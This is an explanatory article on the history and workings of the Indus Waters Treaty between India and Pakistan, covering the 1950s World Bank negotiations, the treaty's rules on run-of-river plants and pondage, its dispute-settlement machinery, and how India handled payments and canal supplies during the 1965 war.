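# The Indus Waters Treaty: cooperation that survived wars without leading to peace

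## How did India and Pakistan come to divide the Indus rivers?

The Indus Waters Treaty is an agreement between India and Pakistan on the use of the six main rivers of the Indus basin. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, and Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, signed it in Karachi on 19 September 1960, after more than eight years of talks under the World Bank. It gives India the waters of the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej (the Eastern rivers) and Pakistan those of the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab (the Western rivers), though India may make limited use of the Western rivers. The two governments kept carrying out the treaty through several wars, but it never led to a wider settlement between them. India stopped in April 2025, saying it was holding the treaty in "abeyance". A Court of Arbitration ruled on 31 August 2026 that the treaty remains in force, and India rejects the ruling.

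The Eastern rivers carry about 41 billion cubic metres of water in an average year, and the Western rivers about 167 billion. Much of the plain they cross is too dry to farm on rain alone. Under British rule, engineers covered it with one of the largest canal networks in the world, built for a single administration.

### One canal system, two countries

The dispute over the Indus rivers is older than the border between India and Pakistan. In 1939 the downstream province of Sindh complained about a dam that Punjab, upstream, planned to build at Bhakra on the Sutlej. The colonial government appointed a commission, but both provinces rejected its findings. Their chief engineers, who served under the same government, kept meeting and had a draft agreement by September 1945. The provinces did not accept that either, and early in 1947 the dispute went to London. *Water rationality* (Alam 1998),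 a doctoral thesis based on the World Bank's own files, describes the dispute in detail.

That single government ended with partition, which Britain had 73 days to carry out, according to a case study from Oregon State University. The lawyer Cyril Radcliffe had to draw a line through Punjab according to where Muslims and non-Muslims lived. He asked whether the two countries might run the canals together, but both sides' representatives refused. The line left India with the headworks (the gates where a canal takes its water from the river) at Madhopur on the Ravi and Ferozepur on the Sutlej, while long stretches of the canals they fed lay in Pakistan. Radcliffe could only express hope that the two countries would later find "some joint control and management".

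The dispute over Kashmir made dividing the rivers harder, because the three Western rivers run through Kashmir before they reach the plains of Pakistan. Kashmir was one of the princely states, which Britain had ruled through local princes, and at independence each prince had to choose between India and Pakistan. According to a history from Brookings (2009), a Washington research institute, Kashmir's maharaja, Hari Singh, put off the choice. He was a Hindu, most of his subjects were Muslim, and his state bordered both countries. Fighters from Pakistan invaded in October 1947, Hari Singh joined India to get its army's help, and the two countries fought over Kashmir until a ceasefire at the start of 1949. Each has held part of Kashmir ever since and disputes the other's hold on the rest.

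In Punjab, the canals ran as before under a standstill agreement that the chief engineers of the two halves had signed in December 1947. It was due to expire on 31 March 1948, and West Punjab, on the Pakistani side, asked for an extension only in the last days. On 1 April East Punjab shut off the water to the Dipalpur Canal and to the main branches of the Upper Bari Doab Canal, which supplied Lahore.

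The volume was small compared with the flow of the whole basin, but the stoppage came when the winter crop still needed water to ripen and the summer crop needed it for sowing. About 5.5% of Pakistan's cropland for the coming season depended on those canals. East Punjab's officials later said they had feared that if the water kept flowing without an agreement, West Punjab might acquire a legal right to it. They had acted without the approval of the government in Delhi, and Nehru is thought to have rebuked them afterwards. Alam shows that participants on the two sides remembered the episode very differently. N. D. Gulhati, who later led India's delegation, wrote that "some irrigation channels near Lahore became dry". Chaudhri Muhammad Ali, later prime minister of Pakistan, wrote of "Machiavellian duplicity", though in the same passage he also blamed West Punjab for complacency.

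The water came back after about five weeks. Ministers from both countries met in Delhi and signed an accord on 4 May 1948. Under it, East Punjab would restore the supply but could reduce it step by step, so that West Punjab had time to find other sources. West Punjab would pay charges for the water, and a third party would hold the disputed portion. The two governments would meet again to reach a lasting solution.

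India and Pakistan soon disagreed about what they had signed. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026), an article whose text an Indian embassy has also posted on its website, reads the accord as denying West Punjab any right to a share of East Punjab's waters, and adds that Pakistan denounced it on 23 August 1950. According to Alam, the negotiators put off the question of rights because they could not agree on it, and Nehru remembered the meeting the same way in 1960. Alam's reading seems better, since the accord called for more talks on the disputed points. Pakistan later claimed that it had signed under compulsion, with its canals dry, and asked for a ruling from the International Court of Justice. India refused, and Nehru wrote in October 1950 that letting outsiders decide would be unworthy of two independent nations.

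### The bet on cooperation

The way out came from David Lilienthal, an American who wanted to use the water dispute for a larger purpose. He had chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, the US federal agency that built and ran dams along an entire river system. In February 1951, after briefings from US officials, he toured India and Pakistan for the magazine *Collier's*, and that August he published "Another 'Korea' in the Making?". He wrote that "no army, with bombs and shellfire, could devastate a land as thoroughly" as India could devastate Pakistan by permanently closing the rivers, but added that India had never threatened to do so.

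Lilienthal argued that India and Pakistan were close to war over Kashmir and could not negotiate about it until tempers cooled, but that they could work together on something both needed. He thought that if they developed and ran the Indus system jointly, with new dams and canals, each would have more water, and the habit of working together would create a sense of community that "might, in time, lead to a Kashmir settlement".

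Political scientists call this idea functionalism, the theory that states can build peace by first cooperating on practical, technical tasks. David Mitrany gave it its best-known statement in the 1940s. Two governments that cannot agree on a border may still agree on postal routes or river gauges, because both lose if nobody does the work. The officials who do it get used to each other, each country comes to rely on the arrangement, and one shared task soon creates a need for the next. This spread of cooperation to other tasks, and eventually to political questions, is called spillover. The usual example is Western Europe, where six governments first pooled their coal and steel and some years later opened a common market in other goods.

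Lilienthal also had Cold War motives. Mehsud (2020) argues in *Lilienthal's 'Another "Korea" in the making?'* that the article's main purpose was to contain Soviet influence in South Asia, and Lilienthal did see India as a country that Washington might still win over. But the Cold War aim and the peacemaking aim both called for less hostility between India and Pakistan. An internal US State Department document from late 1951 records informal approval of the plan as a possible "step in the direction of Indo-Pakistan cooperation".

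The World Bank had its own reasons to like the idea. It had refused both countries loans for works on the disputed rivers because nobody could tell whose water it was. Its president, Eugene Black, wrote to the two prime ministers on 6 September 1951 and offered the Bank's good offices, meaning it would help the two sides talk without deciding anything itself. It would also consider lending money for whatever they agreed. Davidson Sommers, a senior Bank official, later remarked that such an offer lacks "the necessary sex appeal" without a hint of finance.

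Nehru accepted within three weeks, though nearly everyone involved had expected him to refuse. His nephew B. K. Nehru, who represented India at the Bank, asked how he could take outside help on water when he refused it on Kashmir, and Nehru answered that this was not a political question. Black took the same position. In a second letter, of 8 November 1951, he stipulated that the two countries should solve the problem "on a functional and not a political plane", without regard to past claims, and should develop the basin as a single unit. A working party of Indian, Pakistani and Bank engineers would draw up the plan. In a 1961 interview that Alam quotes, Black said he had been naive to feel "that engineers were different from other people".

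From the start, Lilienthal and Washington wanted the water talks because they might lead to talks on Kashmir, but the two governments agreed to them on the understanding that they would not. Nehru told the Bank in his letter of acceptance that the canal dispute "has nothing to do with the Kashmir issue". Pakistan's prime minister, Liaquat Ali Khan, wrote that neither side should use one dispute to hold up another, though he had told Lilienthal that it was unrealistic to try to settle the water dispute before Kashmir. George McGhee, the US assistant secretary of state for the region, thought the distinction was shaky, since a water settlement would itself require both governments to reverse basic policies. Even Lilienthal warned the Bank in October 1951 that the functional approach would be futile unless the governments first reached a clear political agreement on its principles.

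### Why the engineers could not settle it

The Bank had to reassure Pakistan before the engineers could meet. Lilienthal had wanted a guarantee that Pakistan would keep the water it was already using, but Black's letter had left that out. In March 1952, after months of visits, the Bank obtained a weaker promise that neither side would reduce the water the other was using while the talks lasted. The working party first met that May.

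By early 1954 the engineers agreed on how much water the rivers could not usefully supply, how much dams could store and where to put them, and whether the proposed works were feasible. They also agreed to plan on a cautious estimate of the flow, because the average was not dependable enough. They could not agree on who would get the water, or from which river. India wanted the Sutlej for new canals in dry country, some of them for refugees from Pakistan. Pakistan already had farms that depended on the Sutlej and the Ravi, and wanted them to keep getting the same water from the same rivers.

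In October 1953 each delegation put forward its own plan for the basin. These are the shares in each, with the Bank's plan of the following February for comparison, in billions of cubic metres a year:

| Plan | For Pakistan | For India |
|---|---|---|
| India's, 1953 | 111 (76%) | 36 (24%) |
| Pakistan's, 1953 | 127 (87%) | 19 (13%) |
| World Bank's, 1954 | 120 (82%) | 27 (18%) |

India proposed to take all the water from the Eastern rivers and 7% of the water from the Western ones. Pakistan proposed to leave India only the water it was already using and keep the rest. Both countries had in effect given up on developing the basin as a unit before the World Bank did.

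The two plans were about 16 billion cubic metres apart. That gap may have been bridgeable, but neither delegation could make concessions. Each government had a legal case to protect, and John Laylin, an American lawyer who acted for Pakistan, told the Bank that the engineers could not agree even on separate parts of a plan because each side feared that a concession would count against it if the talks later failed.

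The clearest test of Black's theory that engineers could get past politics came outside Washington. In the spring of 1953 each country appointed a commissioner to check that the promise on supplies was kept. G. R. Garg of India and K. A. Ghafoor of Pakistan had worked together as junior engineers before partition, and Ghafoor described Garg as a close friend. Ghafoor wrote warmly and proposed that they meet to agree on a simple way of exchanging data. Garg replied that he was satisfied that India was keeping its word, had received no complaints, and saw no need to meet. Ghafoor then sent him a list of thirty-three telegrams in which Pakistani canal officers had reported shortages. Nobody on the Indian side had acknowledged any of them. That autumn each country's army kept the other's engineers away from parts of the rivers and canals they needed to measure. Their shared profession and friendship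 did not keep politics out of the work. Alam puts most of the blame on Indian obstruction, but the Indian government did not open its archives to her, so its own account of these months is missing.

### Dividing the rivers instead

On 5 February 1954 the Bank went beyond helping the two countries negotiate and proposed its own plan. Pakistan would have the Western rivers and India the Eastern ones. During a transition period, Pakistan would build link canals to carry water from the Western rivers to farms that had depended on the Eastern ones, and India would pay for the canals to the extent that it benefited from them.

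The Bank favoured dividing the rivers because there was not enough water to meet every demand, two sovereign states could not plan as one economic unit, and the delegations had incompatible ideas about existing sources of supply. If each country had its own rivers and its own works on its own land, neither could interfere with the other's supply and they would have less to quarrel about. The Bank denied that it had split the difference, but its figures fall within a billion cubic metres of the midpoint between the two 1953 plans.

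The Bank's proposal was a large change from Lilienthal's idea that India and Pakistan should run the rivers together as one system, which was supposed to bring them closer. The Bank now offered peace on the rivers by leaving the two countries as little as possible to manage jointly.

India accepted the plan in principle in March 1954. It complained that it would have to give up water that flowed through its own territory, which would leave much dry land as desert forever, and that it would have to pay Pakistan as well. But it had got nearly everything it had asked for on the Sutlej.

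Pakistan had more to lose. Its most productive districts would have to give up rivers that reached them directly and rely on long canals that had not yet been built. The plan made no provision for reservoirs, although the Western rivers run low in the weeks when one crop is ripening and the next needs sowing. The arrangement would also be permanent. "Money for water is no proposition," Pakistan's representatives told the Bank that June. A British official wrote in reply that Pakistan would have less water than it had now if the present situation lasted, but that it could not count on this. If the talks collapsed, he wrote, India would probably cut the supply to well below what the Bank was offering. Given what East Punjab had done in 1948, his warning was hard to dismiss, and it is probably the main reason Pakistan stayed in the talks.

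Pakistan gave a qualified acceptance at the end of July 1954. By then India considered the talks over and no longer felt bound by its promise on supplies, and the Bank did not get both delegations back to Washington until December. The Bank also changed its own team. Sommers and his colleague W. A. B. Iliff told Black that this was no longer "a pure engineering matter" and needed somebody with more political sense, and Black gave the job to Iliff.

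From 1955 Iliff worked on two tracks. One was a series of short seasonal agreements on how much water India could withdraw for its new canals at Bhakra while Pakistan finished its first link canals. The two sides argued bitterly over these agreements. Iliff remembered days of debate over five or ten cubic feet a second, "not much more than would fill a good bath", in a system that carries many thousands. But most of the agreements held, and they kept the dispute from escalating while the larger talks dragged on.

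On the other track, the permanent division of the rivers, Pakistan won its main point. The Bank had hired American consultants to check whether the Western rivers could replace Pakistan's lost water in every season, and early in 1956 they reported that the rivers could not. In a memorandum of 21 May 1956, the Bank accepted that Pakistan would need storage dams as well as canals. This made the settlement workable for Pakistan but much more expensive.

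The outline of the treaty was now in place, four years before the signing, but Pakistan had no government able to accept it. Cabinets there lasted only months, and politicians expected that signing away three rivers would end their careers. As late as 1957 the prime minister was still asking for the International Court to hear the dispute. Pressure was growing on the Indian side too. In March 1958 India's irrigation minister, S. K. Patil, told parliament that India would stop supplying water to Pakistan in 1962, though he softened this in June. In October 1958 General Ayub Khan took power in a coup, and as a military ruler he could make a decision that elected ministers had avoided for four years. Alam dates Pakistan's willingness to divide the basin from the coup.

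### Who paid for the division

Dividing the rivers on these terms meant building new canals in Pakistan to deliver water that farmers already received by another route. India, Pakistan and the Bank all accepted in principle that India should contribute, because the canals would free the Eastern rivers for Indian use, but they disagreed about how much. In 1956 a lawyer working for India tried to show the Bank that India would not benefit from the works at all. The Bank had at first intended India to bear the cost, and India refused.

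The money came from a fixed Indian payment and a great deal of foreign aid. India agreed to pay £62,060,000 in ten equal annual instalments into a fund administered by the Bank, according to an article from the London School of Economics. On the day the treaty was signed, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany signed a separate agreement with Pakistan and the Bank, under which they contributed grants and loans to the fund. The American share was by far the largest, at $482 million, according to a letter written from the Mangla dam site during construction and now on the website of the Institute of Current World Affairs (2015). It consisted of $177 million given in dollars, the equivalent of $235 million given in rupees, and a $70 million loan on easy terms. This was nearly three times the contribution of India, which was gaining the rivers and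 whose payment was worth about $174 million at the exchange rate of the time. The donors had to add more in 1964.

Pakistan used this money to build its link canals and the Mangla dam on the Jhelum, and later a second large dam at Tarbela on the Indus. India agreed to keep supplying Pakistan with water from the Eastern rivers during a ten-year transition while the work was done. Nehru told the Indian parliament that India had purchased a settlement.

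Although many writers conclude that finance was decisive in securing the treaty, Alam argues that the governments' willingness to settle mattered more. The timing partly supports her, since the Bank had held out the prospect of finance from 1951, and for seven years that was not enough to get Pakistan to agree. But it is difficult to see what Ayub could have agreed to in 1960 without the money. Pakistan could not afford the dams and India was unwilling to pay for them, and without the dams about a million acres of Pakistani farmland would have had no reliable river.

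Iliff signed the treaty for the Bank, along with Nehru and Ayub. *Case Study 3* (2007), a study of the basin in a textbook on shared rivers, calls it the only water treaty that physically divides a river system between the countries along it, and the only one that a third party both brokered and signed. Article XI reflects the old fear of giving something away, providing that nothing in the treaty establishes any general principle of law or precedent.

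## What does the treaty require, and who decides when the two sides disagree?

The treaty that Nehru, Ayub and Iliff signed has twelve articles and eight annexures. The articles state the main duties in fairly general terms, while the annexures specify details such as the height of a turbine's intake and the number of acres India may irrigate in each river's basin. Eight years of talks had shown that neither government would leave much to the other's goodwill. The treaty came into force on 12 January 1961, retroactive to 1 April 1960.

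### Whole rivers instead of shares of water

Neither country has a right to a fixed quantity of water. India's Ministry of Water Resources told parliament that the treaty "did not make any volumetric allocation", and gave the average flows that the negotiators had used: 32.8 million acre-feet a year in the Eastern rivers and 135.6 million in the Western rivers. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.) India therefore has the rivers that carry about 20% of the water, and Pakistan has those that carry the other 80%.

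These percentages describe the rivers and are not entitlements. If the Chenab runs low because less snow fell in the mountains, Pakistan gets less water and has no claim against India. Once the ten-year transition ended, the two governments no longer had to agree on a figure, which spared them the seasonal haggling of the 1950s. However, this also means the treaty has no rule for sharing water in a drought.

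Article II gives India unrestricted use of the Eastern rivers. The Ravi and the Sutlej cross the border more than once before they finally enter Pakistan, and in those stretches Pakistan must let the water flow, except for household use and uses that don't consume water. Pakistan may also irrigate some land from four small tributaries of the Ravi. ISAS (2026), a South Asia research institute at the National University of Singapore, estimates that India's dams and canals now capture about 95% of the water in the Eastern rivers, and that the remaining flow of the Ravi is about two million acre-feet.

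Pakistan's right to the Western rivers is more complicated. Under Article III, India must let all their water flow, except for certain uses, and Pakistan receives whatever India is obliged to let flow. How much water Pakistan can count on therefore depends on how broadly the exceptions are read. A Court of Arbitration has been hearing a case that Pakistan brought about this, but India does not accept the court's authority and refuses to take part. The court's *Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026) restates its reading that letting the water flow is the general rule and power generation is an exception, to be construed strictly but not so strictly that India could build no plants.

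### What India may do on the Western rivers

India may take water from the Western rivers for homes and towns, and may use the rivers for purposes that consume no water, such as navigation and fishing. It may also use them for farming, storing a limited amount of water and generating electricity, and a separate annexure sets numerical limits for each of these uses.

Annexure C lets India irrigate 701,000 acres beyond what it was irrigating from these rivers in 1960. More than half of the extra land is in the Jhelum basin. But India may develop only 270,000 of those acres until it has built reservoirs and can release water from them. This condition protects Pakistan in the dry months, when the rivers are lowest, because India can replace the water its new fields take with water stored from the summer flood.

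Annexure E caps the reservoirs at 3.6 million acre-feet in total, less than 3% of what the Western rivers carry in a year. Of this, 1.25 million is for general purposes, 1.6 million for power and 0.75 million for holding back floods. The annexure also divides these amounts among the rivers. On the main stem of the Chenab, for example, India may build storage only for power.

Annexure D treats run-of-river plants differently. These hydroelectric plants use the river's natural flow and keep only a small working store, called pondage. The annexure does not limit how many of them India may build or how much electricity they may generate, because the water returns to the river after passing through the turbines. Pakistan loses almost none of it over a year.

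India could still change when the water arrives. Holding back a river at sowing time, or releasing a large volume during a flood, can do a lot of damage downstream without consuming any water. Annexure D therefore limits how much water India can control at each plant by restricting how India builds and runs it.

Paragraph 8 sets the design rules. The lower part of a reservoir, called dead storage, normally stays full while the plant works. A dam with large gates near the bottom can drain this water too, and can then hold back the river while the reservoir refills. India may therefore put outlets below the top of the dead storage only where it needs them to control sediment or for some other technical purpose. These outlets must be as small and as high as sound and economical design permits. Similar wording applies to spillway gates, which let floodwater past the dam, and to turbine intakes.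 Himalayan rivers carry a lot of silt, and engineers like low gates because they can flush it out. Several of the later disputes were about how far the need to flush silt justifies a design that also gives India more control over the river.

Paragraph 15 governs how the plants operate. In any seven days, a plant must release as much water as it receives. In any 24 hours, it must release between 30% and 130% of what it receives. The rules are tighter on the main stem of the Chenab. Plants above the town of Ramban must release at least 50% of inflow each day, and plants below it must release all of each day's inflow within the same day.

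The treaty has separate rules for the first filling of a reservoir, which takes much more water than daily operation. Unless the two countries' commissioners agree otherwise, India may fill a reservoir on the Chenab only between 21 June and 31 August, when the river is high. During the filling, India must keep at least 55,000 cubic feet a second flowing above Merala, where Pakistan's canals draw on the river.

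The operating rules work only if India obeys them every day, in places that Pakistani engineers seldom see. The design rules require less trust, because a small pool cannot hold back much water however the plant is run, so Pakistan has fought hardest over design. The Court of Arbitration took the same view in November 2025, when it decided that India cannot meet a design rule by promising to run the plant with restraint.

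### How the pondage limit works

Paragraph 8(c) sets the most important number in a plant's design by limiting pondage to "twice the Pondage required for Firm Power". Firm power is the electricity a plant can generate at the river's minimum mean discharge. To find that discharge, an engineer divides each year into ten-day periods, averages each period's flow across all the years of record, or at least the latest 25, and takes the lowest average.

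The engineer then calculates how much water the plant would have to store, with the river at that level, to match changes in electricity demand over a day and a week. The legal maximum is twice this volume.

Suppose a plant is planned on a river with a minimum mean discharge of 100 cubic metres a second. Its designers expect it to stand idle for 12 hours a day and to pass 200 cubic metres a second through its turbines for the other 12. During the idle hours, the plant has to store all the water the river brings, which is 100 cubic metres a second × 43,200 seconds = 4.32 million cubic metres. The limit is double that, or 8.64 million cubic metres.

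Suppose instead that the designers expect steadier demand, so that the plant passes 80 cubic metres a second for 12 hours and 120 for the other 12. While passing 80, it has to store only the remaining 20 cubic metres a second of the river's flow. Over 12 hours that comes to 0.864 million cubic metres, and the limit falls to 1.73 million.

| Invented plant, river at 100 m³/s | On and off | Nearly steady |
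|---|---|---|
| Flow through turbines, 12 hours | 0 m³/s | 80 m³/s |
| Flow through turbines, other 12 hours | 200 m³/s | 120 m³/s |
| Pondage needed | 4.32 million m³ | 0.864 million m³ |
| Legal limit | 8.64 million m³ | 1.73 million m³ |
| How long a pool of that size could hold back the whole river | 24 hours | 4.8 hours |

The river and the daily volume of water through the turbines are the same in both columns. Only the assumed pattern of use differs, and it changes the limit fivefold. The operating rules cannot be used to choose between the two patterns, because both release exactly as much water every 24 hours as flows in.

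Real calculations run over a week, which gives the designer still more room. The Court of Arbitration reproduces India's calculation for Kiru, a 624-megawatt plant on the Chenab. The minimum mean discharge there is 65 cubic metres a second, and the turbines can take 586. India assumed that the plant would run at full power for about an hour each evening from Saturday to Monday and for two and three-quarter hours each evening from Tuesday to Friday. On that schedule the pool fills over the weekend, reaches its highest level on Tuesday afternoon and its lowest on Friday night. It holds 10.11 million cubic metres more at the highest level than at the lowest, so India put the limit at twice that, 20.22 million.

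If the plant spread the week's roughly 14 hours of generation evenly over seven evenings, with India's other figures unchanged, it would need about 3.9 million cubic metres of pondage and the limit would be about 7.7 million. By assuming that demand bunches up in the middle of the week, India raised the limit to more than two and a half times that. But India does not always build up to the maximum. It designed Kiru with a pool of only 10.5 million cubic metres, about half of what its own calculation allowed. That pool would still be too large if the even schedule were the right one.

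A plant's power rating is a poor guide to how much water it can hold back. Dul Hasti, at 780 megawatts, has a pool of 8 million cubic metres, while Nimo Bazgo, at 45 megawatts, has one of 9.72 million. Larger turbines allow more storage because they can use up the stored water faster, which leaves more hours for storing it. But once they can use a day's water in a short burst, making them bigger adds almost nothing. The expected pattern of demand, which India forecasts itself, has far more effect.

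The treaty defines pondage as storage "of only sufficient magnitude" to meet the daily and weekly swings in the plant's load. This definition rules out excess storage but gives no method for checking a load forecast. In May 2026 the arbitrators tried to solve this by requiring the assumed load pattern to match how the plant will actually run.

### Data, notices and inspections

Much of the treaty is about sharing information, because Pakistan cannot challenge a calculation it has not seen. Article VI requires both governments to exchange daily records of river levels and flows, water going into and out of reservoirs, and withdrawals and releases at government canals. Each sends the figures monthly, within three months of the end of the month they cover. Either can ask for some of them sooner if it needs them to run its own works.

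A separate provision, Article IV, requires each country to tell the other, as early as it can, about unusual reservoir releases and flood flows that may affect it. India did more than this. Its Ministry of Water Resources describes an arrangement, which the two countries reviewed every year, for sending Pakistan flood data from 1 July to 10 October. The ministry calls this a gesture of goodwill. Pakistan depended on these data to prepare for floods, but had a weaker legal claim to them than to the monthly records.

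The duty to give notice of new works also varies in strength. Under Article VII, a country that plans works on any of the six rivers must notify the other if it thinks they would materially affect that country. The building country makes that judgement, but it must supply data on request even if it expects no such effect. India has no such discretion over run-of-river plants on the Western rivers. At least six months before it starts building in the river, it must send Pakistan the flow records, the pondage calculation, the expected variations in discharge and the capacity of the turbines. Very small plants on tributaries come under lighter rules.

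Pakistan then has three months to object that the design breaks the rules in paragraph 8. If it does not reply in time, India may treat it as having no objection. An objection opens the procedure for settling disagreements, but it is not a veto, and no clause obliges India to stop work in the meantime. This is a weakness for Pakistan, since six months' notice is short in the planning of a large dam and a finished dam is very hard to alter. The Court of Arbitration has therefore called the six months a minimum. It holds that India must give notice while it can still change the design, and that in a disagreement over pondage India must show that its figure complies.

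The Permanent Indus Commission handles these exchanges. Article VIII requires each government to appoint a commissioner, who should ordinarily be a senior engineer, and the two together form the commission. It has no chairman and no casting vote, so it can decide only when both commissioners agree. They must meet at least once a year, alternately in India and Pakistan, and whenever either asks. Every five years they make a general tour of the rivers, and either can call for a prompt inspection of a particular site. They report to their governments each year, and each has diplomatic privileges in the other's country.

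Because of these duties, neither commissioner could lawfully refuse a meeting or a site visit after 1960. Before the treaty, in 1953, Garg had refused to meet Ghafoor.

The treaty allows joint development but does not require it. Article VII states that the two countries have a common interest in making the best use of the rivers and may undertake engineering works together if both agree. Little else of Lilienthal's plan remains in the text.

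### From a question to a court

Article IX divides disagreements between the two countries into three categories, each handled by a different body. A disagreement begins as a "question", becomes a "difference" if the commission cannot resolve it, and in some cases then becomes a "dispute".

Suppose India sends Pakistan the design of the invented plant above, with the larger pool, and Pakistan objects that nobody will run the plant that way. Under the treaty, this objection is a "question", which the commission must examine first. The same is true of any disagreement about what the treaty means, how it applies, or whether something has happened that would breach it. The treaty gives the commissioners no deadline, so a question can stay with them for years.

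If the two commissioners cannot agree, their disagreement becomes a "difference". Annexure F lists 23 kinds of difference that a Neutral Expert can decide, including whether a plant's design meets the rules in paragraph 8. The Neutral Expert is a highly qualified outside engineer, and either commissioner can ask for one without the other's consent. If one side argues that the matter is not on the list, the expert hears both sides and decides that question too.

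The expert's decision on anything on the list is final, and it binds both governments and any later court for the plant in question. In 2007, an expert ruled on Pakistan's objections to the Baglihar plant. But if one country claims money for harm, an expert can hear the claim only if both commissioners agree.

A difference becomes a dispute if it falls outside the list, or if the expert concludes that it does. Suppose Pakistan complains that India wants to divert the invented plant's water into another river, and the two sides disagree about whether the treaty permits this at all, which is a legal question. The commission reports its points of agreement and disagreement to the two governments, and either government can invite the other to negotiate. They may bring in a mediator. If they still can't settle the dispute, it goes to a Court of Arbitration.

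*The Indus waters treaty (2026)*, a legal analysis in the Bhutanese press that India's embassy in Bhutan has posted on its website, concludes that a court can be set up only by agreement or after negotiation or mediation has failed. That is close to the text of Article IX but leaves out who decides that the talks have failed. Once talks have begun, either government may ask for a court if "in its opinion" they are unlikely to succeed. It may also ask a month after inviting the other side to negotiate if it concludes that the other side is causing delay, so a government cannot keep a dispute out of court by refusing to negotiate.

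Neither government can block the court by refusing to appoint arbitrators. A full court has seven members. Each government chooses two, and the other three, called umpires, are a chairman, an engineer and an international lawyer. If the governments cannot agree on the umpires or on who should choose them, they draw lots between pairs of office-holders named in the treaty. The chairman is chosen by the UN secretary-general or the president of the World Bank, the engineer by the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or the rector of Imperial College London, and the lawyer by the chief justice of the United States or the lord chief justice of England. The court can work with just the three umpires and two other members. The present court has five members because India appointed none.

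The court can order interim measures and award compensation. It must decide according to the treaty, and may use other international law only as far as needed to interpret or apply the treaty. Its award is binding and cannot be appealed. In 2025 the Court of Arbitration ruled that its general interpretations bind later experts and courts, so that Pakistan would not have to argue the same point again at every dam. That makes an award more valuable to Pakistan and more burdensome for India, which has many more plants to build.

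Under Article IX, neither government can take a difference to a court while a Neutral Expert is dealing with it, but the article does not clearly settle what happens if the two governments ask for different bodies at almost the same time. This caused trouble in 2016, when Pakistan asked in August for a court to examine two Indian plants and India asked in October for a Neutral Expert.

### What the World Bank may do

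The request for two bodies went to the World Bank, which describes itself as a signatory to the treaty (World Bank, 2018), though people often call it the guarantor. Iliff signed on its behalf only for the provisions on finance, the transition and the settlement of disagreements. The financial and transitional provisions expired long ago.

The World Bank's remaining role is mostly to appoint people. If the two governments cannot agree on a Neutral Expert within a month and have not named someone else to choose one, the Bank appoints one after consulting both. Its president may also be selected by lot to choose the chairman of a court. The Express Tribune reports that by October 2022 the Bank had appointed the engineer Michel Lino as Neutral Expert and the law professor Sean Murphy as chairman of the court. Since then its role has been logistical and financial. It pays the expert's fees and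 expenses from trust funds to which India and Pakistan contribute.

The Bank has no power to interpret the treaty, decide whether a dam complies or punish a country that ignores a ruling. It also cannot decide whether a disagreement belongs with an expert or a court, since the expert and the court each rule on their own competence. But it can delay proceedings by delaying the appointments it makes. After the two requests of 2016, it held up both proceedings for years, though the treaty does not mention such a pause.

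### A treaty about water and nothing else

Article XI makes the old promise to keep water issues separate from the Kashmir dispute legally binding. The treaty governs the two countries' rights "with respect only to the use of the waters of the Rivers" and related incidental matters. Neither the treaty nor anything either country does to carry it out counts as recognising or giving up any other claim. Each government also agrees not to use the treaty to support its claims on any other subject.

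Article XI was useful from the first day because India's works on the Western rivers are largely in the part of Kashmir that India holds and Pakistan claims. Without it, a Pakistani commissioner who accepted a notice about a dam there might seem to accept India's right to govern the place, and an Indian commissioner who took Pakistani engineers to see the dam might seem to concede that Pakistan had an interest in the territory. The article let both do their work without asking their foreign ministries what each visit implied. But it also meant that years of such visits could not count towards a settlement of Kashmir, because the two governments had agreed in advance that the visits would have no bearing on anything outside the treaty.

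Under Article XII, India and Pakistan can modify the treaty only by ratifying another treaty between them. The treaty has no expiry date and no clause that lets one country withdraw by giving notice. Its provisions "shall continue in force until terminated by a duly ratified treaty concluded for ...". The text does not mention suspension, and the two countries now disagree about whether India can stop carrying the treaty out.

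Each government can therefore veto any amendment, and they have never agreed on one. This protects Pakistan, which as the downstream country has the most to lose from a renegotiation. But it also leaves engineers applying rules from 1960 to a very different power system. In the treaty's early decades, Indian plants mainly served nearby towns, whose electricity use at a given hour was fairly easy to predict. Most plants now appear to feed a northern grid with a capacity of about 137,000 megawatts, which has been part of a single national network since 2013. Many other stations can meet the same demand, so there is no longer an obvious "load of the plant" to use in the pondage calculation.

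## How did the treaty keep working through the wars, and why?

Writers on the treaty nearly always say that it survived the wars between India and Pakistan. Chatham House (2026), a London research institute, counts three such wars, and *A Treaty on the Brink* (Kebebew, Pellaton and Tignino, 2025) names the conflicts of 1965 and 1971 and the Kargil fighting of 1999. The treaty survived all three in the sense that neither government renounced it. It is harder to show that both governments kept doing what the treaty required while their armies fought. The evidence for this is fairly good for 1965 and thin for everything after it.

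The 1965 war came halfway through the ten-year transition, when India still owed a yearly instalment and had to release water from the Eastern rivers through its own gates to Pakistani farms. India could easily have stopped the payments or the water.

### Money and water in 1965

The war began in August 1965, when Pakistan sent fighters into the part of Kashmir that India held, and stopped with a UN ceasefire on 23 September. India paid its sixth instalment, about £6.2 million, which fell due on 1 November. That date was more than five weeks after the ceasefire, although accounts of the treaty often say that India paid during the war. Each army was still occupying some of the other country's land when the payment fell due.

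The payment angered many Indian politicians. The Lok Sabha (1965), the lower house of India's parliament, debated it on 10 November. Madhu Limaye moved that India suspend both the payments and the water, because Pakistan had broken other agreements and had attacked in August. Other members wanted the government to review the whole treaty, or to pay nothing until Pakistan released the Indian ships it was holding. Kapur Singh, an opposition member from Punjab, said that paying Pakistan seemed disrespectful to the soldiers who had just died, but he supported the government because he thought the payment was in India's interest.

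The demand about the ships would have tied the treaty to another dispute. Article V already ruled this out for India's payments by requiring it to pay "without deduction or set off" for any financial claim it had on Pakistan outside the treaty.

India's record on water that autumn is worse than its record on money. In *Letter dated 29 November 1965 from the Permanent Representative of Pakistan*, Syed Amjad Ali (1965), Pakistan's ambassador to the UN, sent the secretary-general a copy of his government's protest. Pakistan said India had cut off the Dipalpur Canal at Ferozepur on 23 September, the day of the ceasefire, although it had to supply the canal until 15 October. Pakistan also said that India had sent less than Pakistan's share down the river below Ferozepur since mid-September, and nothing into the Central Bari Doab Channels, which carry water across the border from the Upper Bari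 Doab Canal, although deliveries there were due from 21 September. East Punjab had shut off water at the same two places in 1948.

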